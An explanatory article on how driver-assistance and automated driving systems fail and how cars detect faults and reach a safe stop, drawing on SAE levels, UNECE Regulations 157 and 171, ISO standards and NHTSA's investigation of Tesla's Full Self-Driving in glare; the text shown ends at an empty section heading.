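# Fail-safes and human oversight when driver-assistance and automated driving systems fail

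## What are driver-assistance systems, and in what ways do they fail?

A driver-assistance system steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver supervises. It usually combines two older functions: adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead, and lane centring, which follows the painted lines. Cameras, often with radar, measure the road, and software uses the measurements to steer, brake and accelerate. Some systems also change lanes, turn at junctions and stop at red lights, but the person supervising them is still the driver.

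An automated driving system performs the whole task of driving, sometimes with much the same hardware as a driver-assistance system. It does so only within conditions that its manufacturer has set, called its operational design domain, such as motorways in fair weather below a certain speed. Nobody has to supervise it while it is active. One car can have both kinds of system, so the driver's duties can change during a trip.

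### Who watches the road, and who acts?

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The levels that matter here differ in who watches the road and who acts when something goes wrong.

A Level 2 system handles steering and speed, but it can recognise only some of the objects and events on the road. The driver must watch for the rest, correct the system when it errs and take over immediately when necessary. The driver can't wait for a warning because, as the safety engineer Phil Koopman explains in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the definition of Level 2 doesn't require the system to give one. The driver is supposed to notice the problem.

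At Level 3, the system watches the road, and the driver resumes control when the system issues a takeover request. SAE International compares this to responding to a fire alarm, which people can do without having watched the alarm. After the request, the system must keep driving for at least several seconds. The driver must also react, without a request, to a vehicle failure that anyone in the seat would feel, such as a burst tyre.

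A Level 4 system provides its own fallback if a part fails or the car is about to leave its operational design domain, so the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep. A minimal risk manoeuvre is the set of automatic actions that bring a car to a stop when it cannot continue and nobody takes over. It ends in a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who acts when something goes wrong |
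|---|---|---|
| 2 (driver assistance) | The driver, at all times | The driver, at once, with or without a warning |
| 3 (automated driving) | The system | The driver, after a takeover request or an obvious breakdown |
| 4 (automated driving) | The system | The system, which stops the car if nobody chooses to drive |

At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, but not both. Level 5 is Level 4 without the limits on where and when the system can drive.

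A stopped car is not necessarily safe, which makes it hard to separate Level 3 from Level 4. In a January 2022 post, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society pointed out that SAE's definition lets the minimal risk condition depend on what the particular system can manage, even if that is a stop in a live traffic lane. By that definition, a car that merely stops in its lane when the driver ignores a request to take over would qualify as Level 4, and Level 3 would cease to exist. The post proposes a firmer test based on what a fully working system could have achieved in that car on that road, which is usually a stop outside the traffic lanes. Under this test, a manufacturer promises to reach that result reliably if it calls its system Level 4, but not if it calls it Level 3. Some such test is needed to keep the two levels distinct.

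The level also describes the role that the designers gave the person, regardless of what the person does. A driver who ignores the road while a Level 2 system is engaged is still the driver and is neglecting that role. An onlooker also cannot determine the level by watching the car. Koopman observes that an advanced Level 2 car may behave just like a robotaxi and remain Level 2, because its manufacturer says a human supervisor is responsible for safety.

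### The two UN regulations

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), issued by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the conditions for approving cars with Level 2 systems. These systems must check that the driver is engaged, warn of the failures and limits they detect, and let the driver override them at any time.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in practice a Level 3 system, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original text allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

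Both regulations bind manufacturers, but only in places where governments apply them. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists 61 contracting parties for Regulation 171, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 for Regulation 157. The United States is on neither list. Manufacturers there certify their own cars, and the federal regulator investigates afterwards.

### Four kinds of failure

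Sometimes a part breaks or the software contains a fault. The consequences depend on the level of automation, and SAE International gives three examples. When a camera fails in a simple lane-keeping function, the function displays a malfunction message and switches off, and the driver must steer immediately. When a radar sensor fails in a Level 3 car, the system issues a takeover request and keeps driving for several seconds while it slows down. When a computing module fails in a Level 4 car, a spare module takes over and brings the car to a minimal risk condition.

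ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction, including malfunctions caused by software design errors or worn-out components. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car will be in a situation where it matters, and how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm. The rating determines how rigorous the development work has to be.

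A system can also work exactly as designed and still not be good enough for the situation. This is called a functional insufficiency. The standard example is low sun shining into a forward camera, where the lens is intact and the software runs without error, but the image is nearly useless. ISO 21448, titled "Safety of the intended functionality", addresses such hazards. Engineers who apply it look for the conditions that make a design weakness dangerous, and try to reduce the number of dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. Since nothing is broken, the remedy is not a repair but a better design or a narrower set of conditions in which the system may operate.

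The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which despite its name is a Level 2 system. NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the count had reached nine, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The system relies on cameras alone. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect the conditions impairing its cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

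That last figure is more consistent with a design weakness than with a broken part, though the update might not have affected the other six crashes. NHTSA is still investigating the alleged defect, and the nine crashes are weak evidence of how often glare makes the system fail, because gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the second stage of the investigation covers 3.2 million cars.

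The line between a fault and an insufficiency is not always clear, even though the two have separate standards. UNECE Regulation 171 lists a blocked or misaligned sensor among the failures that a system must be able to detect, so mud on the lens is a failure even if every circuit works. Glare is not on that short list of examples. SAE's definition of a system failure excludes temporary lapses caused by the inherent limits of a Level 1 or 2 design. UNECE Regulation 157 comes closest to naming the problem, with a clause on a "perception malfunction without failure", which should not lead to a hazardous event.

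Driver-assistance systems can also fail when they operate beyond their system boundary, the limit up to which the manufacturer designed them to help. For example, a driver may turn off a motorway onto a country road and leave a motorway-only feature engaged. The feature may keep steering quite well until it meets a crossing tractor, which it was not designed to handle. Koopman attributes numerous severe crashes to Level 2 features that stayed engaged outside their intended conditions, and he doubts that drivers can ensure on their own that those conditions are met. Drivers have no way to measure, for instance, how worn lane paint can be before the camera can no longer follow it.

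A Level 3 or 4 system has to monitor its own operational design domain and refuse to work outside it. But UNECE Regulation 171 requires only that a Level 2 system "aim to detect" the boundaries of its domain, wording that UNECE reserves for things that may not always be achievable. A manufacturer may even declare a boundary that the system cannot detect, if it can justify to the approval authority why this does not make the system unsafe.

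The manufacturer's declarations therefore affect how a failure is classified. If low sun blinds a camera and the car crashes, the cause is a functional insufficiency if the system is meant to handle low sun, but operation beyond the system's limits if the manual excludes it. The physical danger is the same in both cases, but the second classification shifts attention from the design to the person who left the system on.

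People can also misuse a system or misunderstand what it is doing. Koopman mentions deliberate misuse by drivers who attach objects to the steering wheel so that a sensor registers hands, and by others who buy an advanced Level 2 car intending to let it take them home drunk. Other drivers may be confused about which mode is active. When a Level 2 system detects that it has passed a boundary, it drops from active mode into stand-by and stops steering, and a driver who misses the notice may believe that the car is still holding its lane. UNECE tries to prevent such mistakes by requiring a display that cannot be confused with that of an automated driving system. It also forbids the car from switching automatically to another continuous steering or speed function when the driver turns the assistance system off.

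A driver can know that the system is on and still be wrong about who is responsible. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla that July, NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. If that is right, those crashes involved both an insufficiency of the cameras and a misunderstanding by the driver, and should be classified under both. ISO 21448 partly covers such cases, since it also calls on manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

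Role confusion may become harder to avoid as Level 2 systems do more. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council, describes amendments that a UN working party backed in January 2026. They would let a Level 2 car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on it elsewhere. According to the UNECE minutes, Norway's representative welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but feared that the changes could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

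### The glare case

We can use one case to compare what cars and drivers can do. A car is travelling along a motorway at 108 km/h (30 metres per second), with its system active and other traffic ahead. The road bends towards a low sun, and glare blinds the forward camera. This is a functional insufficiency, because no part has broken and the manufacturer has not excluded low sun from the system's operating conditions.

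A car travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, needs 90 metres to stop (v²/2a = 30² ÷ 10) at a firm but not extreme deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. Regulation 157 ties the speed of an automated lane-keeping system to the distance at which it can reliably recognise a target ahead. For 108 km/h that distance, calculated from the regulation's table, is 106 metres. If a stationary car is at the edge of that range, the system has 16 metres, or about half a second of travel, before it must start braking. Glare that shortens the range appreciably uses up this margin unless another sensor fills the gap or the car slows down.

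Suppose first that the car has a Level 2 system. UNECE Regulation 171, which governs vehicle approval, treats the driver as responsible throughout and assumes that the driver will permanently monitor both the surroundings and the system. Drivers' legal duties come from national traffic law. If the software detects the problem, it must tell the driver. If it does not, the driver is still expected to see the traffic ahead and brake without a warning, while looking into the same sun.

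Under Regulation 157, a Level 3 system in the same car must manage every situation, including its own failures. UNECE requires it to have a strategy for conditions that reduce its detection range, such as slowing down or handing back control. The driver may look away from the road but must stay in the seat, belted and able to take over. National law again determines what else the driver may do. Once the system detects that it cannot continue, it must issue a takeover request and keep driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the system must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning the minimal risk manoeuvre, except after a severe failure, when it may begin immediately. At a constant 30 metres per second, the car covers 300 metres of motorway in those ten seconds, using whatever sensing it has left.

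Whether a person can get ready to drive in that time is a question for experiments, but the duty to take over starts with the request. Glare that blinds a camera, unlike a burst tyre, doesn't jolt the driver. If the system doesn't detect the glare, it won't issue a request, and a Level 3 driver who is reading a message hasn't missed anything that SAE or the regulation requires a driver to notice.

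## How does a car detect that its automation is failing?

A car can issue a takeover request, slow down or end its assistance only after its software detects a problem. Monitors are circuits and programs that run alongside the driving software and check its parts, inputs and results for faults. A failure that the system neither detects nor reports to the driver is called a silent failure. Nobody has to watch the road in a Level 3 car, so there may be no human check on a silent failure.

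Backup equipment has the same weakness, since a spare camera doesn't help while the software still relies on the faulty one. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how automated vehicles deal with faults and surprises. It found that designers mostly handle internal faults reactively, with the car starting a fallback once it has observed the fault or reliably inferred it.

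### What each check catches and misses

Hardware self-tests are the simplest monitors. A watchdog timer restarts or shuts down a computer that stops sending a regular signal. Two processor cores can run the same instructions in step while a circuit compares their results. Checksums, short numbers computed from a block of data, show whether an image changed on its way from the camera to the computer. These tests are fast. A computer receiving 30 frames a second from a camera can detect a missing frame in about a thirtieth of a second, during which a car at 108 km/h travels one metre.

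Self-tests can pass even when the data are useless or wrong. A camera facing the sun delivers every frame on time with a valid checksum, and two cores running the same flawed program produce the same wrong answer. Engineers can add image-quality checks that measure contrast, sharpness and the share of pixels at maximum brightness. These catch mud on the lens and much glare, but they are only a rough guide to what the driving software can recognise, because the car ahead may be clear in a very bright image or hidden in an ordinary-looking one.

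Cross-checks compare sensors that work on different principles. A camera records light, radar measures the echoes of radio waves, and lidar measures the echoes of laser pulses. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) point out in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* that the sensors' information overlaps but isn't equivalent, because lighting, weather, geometry and the kind of object affect each sensor differently. If the radar registers a slow vehicle 80 metres ahead and the camera software reports an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison alone doesn't establish which. Radar also picks up echoes from bridges and signs, so a car that braked for every echo without a matching image would often brake unnecessarily.

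Several sensors can also miss the same thing at once. Ferreira and Fallahi score a car's combined sensing as 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂), where each q is one sensor's contribution on a scale from 0 to 1. Two sensors that each contribute 0.9 score 0.99 together. They warn that the formula is not a probability model, so this score does not mean a 99% chance that at least one sensor detects the car ahead. Engineers must account separately for conditions that degrade several sensors at once. Dense fog, for instance, can impair both cameras and lidar. They also test coverage by direction, since a car may have plenty of sensing overall but too little in one region around it.

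Plausibility checks test whether the software's output is physically possible. Suppose the software places the car ahead at 60 metres and, a tenth of a second later, at 40 metres. The gap would have to be closing at 200 metres per second, so at least one of the measurements is wrong. Similar checks compare the steering angle with the car's measured rotation, or reject a lane that doubles in width between two frames. These checks catch jumps and contradictions but miss errors that are physically plausible, such as reporting an empty road when there is a car ahead. They can also reject something real, such as a car that swerves suddenly into view, so engineers can't let the software discard surprising measurements for long.

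Most of the remaining difficulty is in the neural networks that interpret the images. A neural network is a program that engineers train on examples instead of writing out its rules. It usually gives each object it reports a score between 0 and 1, which engineers would like to use as a measure of certainty. That works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. Scores that are calibrated on one set of images may not be calibrated on another, and networks often give high scores to wrong answers.

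A second way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks from different starting points and compare their outputs. If four detect a car and the fifth detects only open road, the disagreement is a warning. But running five networks takes roughly five times the computation, and networks trained on the same images may make the same mistakes.

Uncertainty estimates flag ambiguous objects, such as a distant shape that could be a van or a bridge support. Their most serious gap is that they don't cover objects the network misses. If the software doesn't detect a car, it gives that car no confidence score, so there is no low score to trigger a warning. Some designs avoid this by scoring every patch of road as free or occupied, but they can still give an occupied patch a high score for "free".

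Errors in such an estimate carry over into whatever the car does with it. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a neighbouring vehicle that may cut in. A planner might treat the cut-in as certain once its estimated probability passes an illustrative threshold of 0.95. The response is then safe only if the estimate is well calibrated and reliable.

Another kind of monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data. It may convert each image into a list of numbers that summarises its features, then measure how far that list is from those of the training images. An overturned lorry or a dust storm may be far from any training image, so the monitor can flag it even if the network's own score is high. Harmless novelties, such as an odd advertisement on a bus, may also trigger the monitor. It can also miss familiar conditions in which the network performs badly. A manufacturer's huge collection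 of driving video will include a lot of low sun, for example, so the monitor may not treat glare as unusual.

Zheng and colleagues found that methods for handling unfamiliar inputs rely heavily on testing, whereas designers usually manage physical hazards with formal guarantees, which are proofs that the car will stay within safe limits if certain assumptions hold. Engineers can write equations for how a car moves after a tyre bursts, but not for everything a camera might record. Tests measure how well a detector handles only the unusual images that testers thought to collect.

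The last check covers operating limits, with software comparing the car's position, speed, road type and weather with the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. Ferreira and Fallahi describe methods that detect an approaching limit and reduce what the system does before its performance becomes unsafe. A map can show that the motorway ends in two kilometres, long before camera performance suffers. The check misses limits that the car can't measure, and it depends on an accurate map. It also can't detect a failure within the limits, such as when low sun blinds a system that the manufacturer approved for sunny days.

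### Confident misperception

Suppose that, in the glare case, the low sun hides a stationary car and the software reports an empty lane with a high confidence score. The camera passes its self-tests, an empty lane is physically plausible, the network gives no sign of uncertainty, low sun is common in the training data, and the car is inside its operating limits. Without a second kind of sensor covering the road ahead, only the image-quality check could catch the error, and it may not trigger if most of the picture looks normal.

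A confident misperception is the hardest failure to detect because most monitors look for signs of trouble in the system's parts, inputs or outputs, and a coherent mistake may leave none. The car can detect such a mistake only if something contradicts it, usually information that the mistake hasn't affected.

Earlier images sometimes help the software detect that it has missed something. If it was tracking a car at 100 metres and the car vanishes from the next few frames, a plausibility check can flag the disappearance, because a car leaving the road would first be seen moving away. If glare hid the car from the start, the software has no earlier track to compare with, so this check can't flag the problem. The US regulator NHTSA wrote that in further crashes it found in Tesla's responses, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA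 doesn't give separate counts, although the two failures call for different remedies.

Timing matters as much as detection, and detecting glare before there is anything to hit is far more useful than detecting an obstacle late. Suppose glare cuts the distance at which the camera can recognise a stationary car from 106 metres to 60. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that then brakes at 5 metres per second squared still hits the stationary car at about 62 km/h (√(30² − 2 × 5 × 60) = 17.3 metres per second). If a monitor had detected the glare earlier and slowed the car to 24 metres per second (86 km/h), which takes only 1.2 seconds at the same rate, the car would have stopped within 58 metres of recognising the obstacle.

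Zheng and colleagues discuss a planning method in which the car prepares for several possible situations at once. It keeps a safe response to each until it can tell which is real, much as a driver gets ready to brake near a crossing hidden by a parked van. A car could treat the washed-out part of an image in the same way, as road that may contain a vehicle. This requires the software to mark the area as unknown, but in a confident misperception the software has already marked it as empty.

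### False alarms and thresholds

A monitor usually produces a number, such as an estimate of image quality, and engineers choose the threshold at which that number triggers an alarm. A sensitive threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. The false alarms can easily outnumber the real ones, because driving is normal most of the time.

Suppose a car's automation is degraded during 1 of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and a monitor detects 99% of those minutes but also fires in 1% of normal ones. In 100,000 minutes of driving, 100 are degraded and the monitor detects 99 of them. It also fires in 999 of the 99,900 normal minutes, so the driver gets a false alarm roughly every 100 minutes. Only 99 of the monitor's 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

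The table compares this monitor with two hypothetical alternatives over the same 100,000 minutes.

| Monitor | Real alarms | False alarms | Degraded minutes missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, fires in 1% of normal minutes | 99 | 999 | 1 | 9% |
| Stricter threshold: catches 90%, fires in 0.1% of normal minutes | 90 | 100 | 10 | 47% |
| Two monitors like the one in the top row, which must both fire and whose errors are independent | 98 | 10 | 2 | 91% |

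The stricter threshold removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, but the car misses ten degraded minutes instead of one. Requiring two monitors to agree looks much better, but this assumes their errors are independent. If reflections from a wet road set off both monitors, most of the advantage disappears.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on where the car is. On a road towards the setting sun, where perhaps 1 minute in 10 is degraded, about 92% of the original monitor's alarms would be real. A system that has access to the time, the car's heading and the position of the sun could therefore use a more sensitive threshold there than at noon.

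An alarm that is real only 9% of the time is still worth acting on if missing a degraded minute does more than about ten times as much harm as responding to a false alarm (999 false alarms ÷ 99 real ones). On a motorway, easing off the accelerator probably meets that condition, but hard braking may not, because the car behind could run into the back. It therefore makes sense for a car to respond gently to a weak alarm and keep its strongest responses for alarms more likely to be real. Warnings need the same care because drivers may learn to ignore one that is usually wrong.

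False braking is a familiar complaint. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers an investigation of about 695,000 Tesla cars that opened in February 2022 after a review of complaints about Level 2 systems. When the regulator closed it in June 2026, the file listed 25,900 incidents, or about one for every 27 cars, and no crashes. The count doesn't establish that a mistaken detection caused each incident, but it suggests why a manufacturer would want to make its software less sensitive.

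### The investigation of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA is investigating an alleged defect in FSD's "degradation detection system" (case number EA26002). The system allegedly fails to detect when glare or other poor visibility has impaired the cameras, and fails to warn the driver appropriately.

Tesla developed this monitor when it began dropping radar in mid-2021, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. Without radar, FSD lost an independent measurement to check its cameras against. The monitor has to detect unreliable images from the images themselves or from the software's interpretation of them.

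A fatal crash followed on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024, under a federal order that requires manufacturers to report such incidents. The company began developing an update to the monitor the next day, according to NHTSA. That October, the regulator opened a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million cars. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case, which by then covered 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, to an engineering analysis. The file lists one death and one injury. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

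An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or presses for a recall (Electrek, 2026). It is not a finding of defect, and the agency says only that the available data "raise concerns" about the monitor, both as Tesla first deployed it and after the update.

The letter that NHTSA sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026 breaks detection down into steps. For each condition in which FSD hands control back to the driver, the regulator asked for the time:

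- from when the obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged
- from first detection until any alert to the driver
- from the alert until the system disengages

At 30 metres per second, a car travels 15 metres in each half-second of this sequence. An average detection rate would hide such delays, because a monitor that triggers just before impact still counts as having detected the problem. For the crashes, NHTSA asked how much time passed between the last visibility alert and the impact. It also asked how far FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

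NHTSA also asked about the trade-off between misses and false alarms. It requested the thresholds that trigger each alert, and counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the monitor. It asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had affected the number of real problems that the software missed. According to the letter, a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. There may be a good reason for that change, such as too many false alarms. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain it and to provide any tests of its effect on drivers.

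Earlier in the case, Tesla handed over an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA has now requested everything related to it, including test records and internal messages. The regulator considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone is not enough to infer more than that.

Tesla's position has to be inferred from its dealings with the regulator and its public statements. It estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented them. Tesla was much bolder in an April 2025 earnings call, when it said it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when the update had reached customers or which cars had it, and in the July letter it asked for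 test results that would support the photon-counting claim.

NHTSA also gave Tesla a list of public statements and asked whether each was accurate. One was a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a claim that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. But Tesla states in a footnote on its website that drivers must actively supervise FSD. A driver who believes Musk's statement has less reason to watch for the failures that the monitor misses.

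Tesla did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the March upgrade of the probe, according to *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. Outsiders can't easily check Tesla's data either. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), the company asked NHTSA to withhold the marked parts of a submission about 22 reported incidents, saying they were proprietary.

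Tesla's answers to the July letter were originally due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions, including those on the individual crashes, the alert thresholds, the false-braking changes and the radar document. The deadline for the question about time intervals did not change. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a recall or a decision to close the case.

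### What Regulation 171 requires

UN Regulation 171 treats failures and limits differently. Its original 2024 text requires every system, while active, to be able to detect electrical and non-electrical failures that affect its safe operation. After detecting a failure, the system must end the affected assistance safely, gradually if that is safe, and show the driver at least a visual signal. Features that the failure doesn't affect may continue.

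The system is only required to "aim to detect" system boundaries. UNECE's definition of a boundary includes conditions that impair the system's ability to operate as intended, so blinding glare is better classed as a boundary than as a failure. If the system detects that it has crossed a boundary, it must go into stand-by, notify the driver immediately and withdraw its assistance in a way that the driver can control. If it detects that it is approaching one, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time".

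Manufacturers must also prevent rapid switching between active and stand-by. Otherwise, a row of trees that blocks the sun every second or so could turn the steering assistance on and off. One common solution is to use two thresholds, so that the assistance stops at one level of image quality and returns only at a clearly higher one.

These clauses set no minimum detection rate or limit on false alarms, and they don't define an appropriate lead time in seconds. Much therefore depends on the approval authority's review of the manufacturer's documents. The manufacturer must identify the boundaries its system can detect and explain how the system detects them. The manufacturer must also describe, and where reasonable demonstrate, what happens if the system stays active beyond a boundary.

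If the system can't detect a declared boundary, the manufacturer has to justify this to the authority. An obvious argument is that the supervising driver will see the problem. This is reasonable for a snow-covered lane, which a driver can see at least as well as a camera can, but much weaker for low sun, which can blind the driver and the camera at once.

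## What should the car do when it can no longer drive safely?

When a car detects that something is wrong, it can switch off the affected function, keep it running with reduced performance or carry on as before. The right choice depends largely on who is available to drive. A Level 2 system can switch off because the driver is already supervising, but switching off a Level 3 or 4 system could leave nobody steering.

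### Three responses to a fault

A fail-safe system stops performing its function after a fault and moves to a defined safe state. A fail-degraded system continues with reduced performance, and a fail-operational system continues with full performance, usually because it has spare equipment. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses a taxonomy that also requires the system to stay in a safe state after the fault, meaning one without unreasonable risk. A system that can't do so is fail-unsafe.

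These labels describe one function at a time. A robotaxi that pulls over after its main computer fails stops driving, so its driving function is fail-safe. But its brakes and steering have to work until the car has stopped, so they must be at least fail-degraded.

The table shows typical equipment for each response, although designs vary.

| Response | Braking | Steering | Power | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
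| Fail-safe, with a supervising driver | The driver's foot on hydraulic brakes | The driver's hands on a mechanical steering column | One supply, if the driver can brake and steer without it | One computer, and a monitor that can switch the function off |
| Fail-degraded, able to stop | A second unit that can brake the car, perhaps less hard | A second motor, or half of a divided one, with less force | A separate battery that lasts for the stop | A simpler second computer with its own access to some sensors |
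| Fail-operational, able to drive on | Two units, each capable of full braking | Two motors, each with full force | Two supplies, each able to power everything | Several full computers, and a way to identify the faulty one |

The equipment a car needs therefore depends on what it must do after the fault. In Ferreira and Fallahi's method, engineers decide for each fault whether the car must drive normally, drive with reduced ability or only stop. The method assumes the car can do only as much as its weakest necessary part allows, so two working computers don't help if the only steering motor has failed. They tested it on an invented Level 4 car and found little scope to save money by removing parts alone. Moving and combining parts worked better, but the best design under their main assumptions was only 5.55% cheaper. The costs were illustrative, so the figure is a poor guide to savings on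 real cars.

A Level 3 car also needs backup equipment, because it has to keep driving while it waits for the driver. Zheng and colleagues cite Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system with redundant brakes and steering. They also describe an extreme form of degraded operation called a "Blind Safe Stop", in which a car that has lost all external positioning comes to a stop using only its wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors. The car can estimate its path for a short distance, but it can't detect obstacles on it.

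### Why redundancy disappoints

Suppose a car has two braking channels, each of which fails on average once in 100,000 hours of driving. If the failures are independent, the chance that both channels fail in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10 billion. Now suppose that 5% of failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as water in a shared connector. Those failures alone occur at a rate of 0.05 × 1/100,000 per hour, or once in 2 million hours, so the car loses both channels about 5,000 times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

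A fleet of a million cars, each driving 400 hours a year, drives 400 million hours in total. If the channels failed independently, one car in the fleet would lose both about every 25 years, but with the shared causes this would happen about 200 times a year. Making each channel ten times as reliable would reduce that to 20 times a year, if the shared fraction stayed at 5%. Adding a third identical channel might not help at all, because water in the connector could disable it too.

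Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. It is hard to measure because double failures are rare, so they usually estimate it from experience with similar equipment and a search for shared parts, suppliers, software and maintenance. Separate wiring and batteries reduce the fraction, but temperature or a crash can still affect both channels because they are in the same car.

Hidden faults also make redundancy less reliable. If a spare brake unit fails silently and the car runs for another 1,000 hours before anyone notices, the main unit has about a 1% chance of failing in that period. Spare equipment therefore needs regular tests even though the car rarely uses it.

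Duplicating a learned system is even less useful. Running two neural networks on separate computers protects against a computer failure, but not against mistakes both networks make because they share training images, labels or cameras.

Two networks with no direct connection can still fail together because the same scenes are hard for both. Suppose each network misses 1 stationary car in 1,000. If all the misses were independent, both would miss the same car once in a million encounters. But suppose 1% of encounters happen in glare, where each network misses 8% of the cars. Even if the networks err independently within the glare, both miss the car in 0.01 × 0.08 × 0.08 of all encounters, or about 1 in 16,000, which is more than 60 times the one-in-a-million rate.

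Conventional programs can also fail together, even when they are written separately. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Zheng and colleagues describe a related problem with safety filters, which check the planning software's commands and override dangerous ones. If neither the planner nor the filter models icy roads, the filter may approve a manoeuvre the tyres can't perform. The logic that compares redundant channels and chooses between them can also fail, and Zheng and colleagues say algorithm researchers pay too little attention to this.

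The best protection is a fallback that differs from the main system where shared mistakes are most likely. For example, a second computer could use radar or lidar and hand-written braking rules instead of another camera network. It would drive badly, but it only needs to stop the car. Developers would still have to test it thoroughly, because faults in a fallback that rarely runs can go unnoticed for a long time.

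### Choosing where to stop

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), better known by its number, ISO 23793-1, provides a framework for minimal risk manoeuvres in cars at Levels 3 to 5. There are three types:

- In a straight stop, the car brakes without controlling its position in the lane.
- In an in-lane stop, it brakes and steers to stay in its lane.
- In a road-shoulder stop, it changes lanes if necessary and stops outside the traffic.

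The first part of the standard sets detailed requirements only for the two simpler types. It applies when the system can no longer perform the driving task, so a temporary pause within the operational design domain counts as ordinary driving. Once the manoeuvre begins, the system can't return to normal operation by itself. ISO defines the aim as the safest stop the car can achieve, even if it takes longer. The car may break traffic rules in doing so, for instance by stopping in a lane.

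ISO doesn't specify how to detect a failure or when to start the manoeuvre, because the industry hasn't agreed how to classify the many possible causes. It treats a fault that completely disables the automated driving system as a separate problem. A different function of the car then has to bring it to a controlled stop.

The choice between the three types depends on what still works and what surrounds the car. A shoulder stop requires a usable shoulder, working steering and enough sensing to find a gap in the traffic. If any of these is missing, the car can try an in-lane stop, which still requires it to detect where its lane goes. If that isn't possible either, the car makes a straight stop. According to *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026), from Keio University in Japan, a car should generally prefer the shoulder and avoid switching to a more complex manoeuvre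 once it has begun a simpler one. A car that loses its rear radar on the way to the shoulder can therefore switch to an in-lane stop.

The Keio researchers also examined how sensor failures limit the car's options. Their model car has one lidar, eight radars and four cameras. Losing the sensors on one side makes a lane change in that direction risky. Losing the front camera is worse, because the car can no longer detect the lane markings and may be unable to keep its lane or change it reliably. The researchers propose placing virtual objects in the areas that the car can't sense, so that it manoeuvres as if something might be there. This strategy reduced the risk of a collision in simulations of three motorway scenarios, which is limited evidence. The analysis also assumes that a failed sensor produces no data at all, whereas a camera blinded by glare still produces some.

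The front camera matters a great deal in the glare case because the road bends. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 112.5 metres to stop. If the bend has a radius of 1,000 metres and the car brakes in a straight line, it ends up about 6 metres to the side of its original path (112.5² ÷ 2,000), which is more than the width of a lane. On this road, a straight stop could put the car in the next lane or against the barrier.

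An in-lane stop may still be possible if the car can find its lane without the camera. ISO's definition of a lane boundary allows the car to use a digital map, crash barriers or other detectable features where no marking is visible. A car with lidar and an accurate map could follow the barrier round the bend, but one that relies on cameras alone would have to extrapolate from the last markings it detected.

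### Planning the stop in advance

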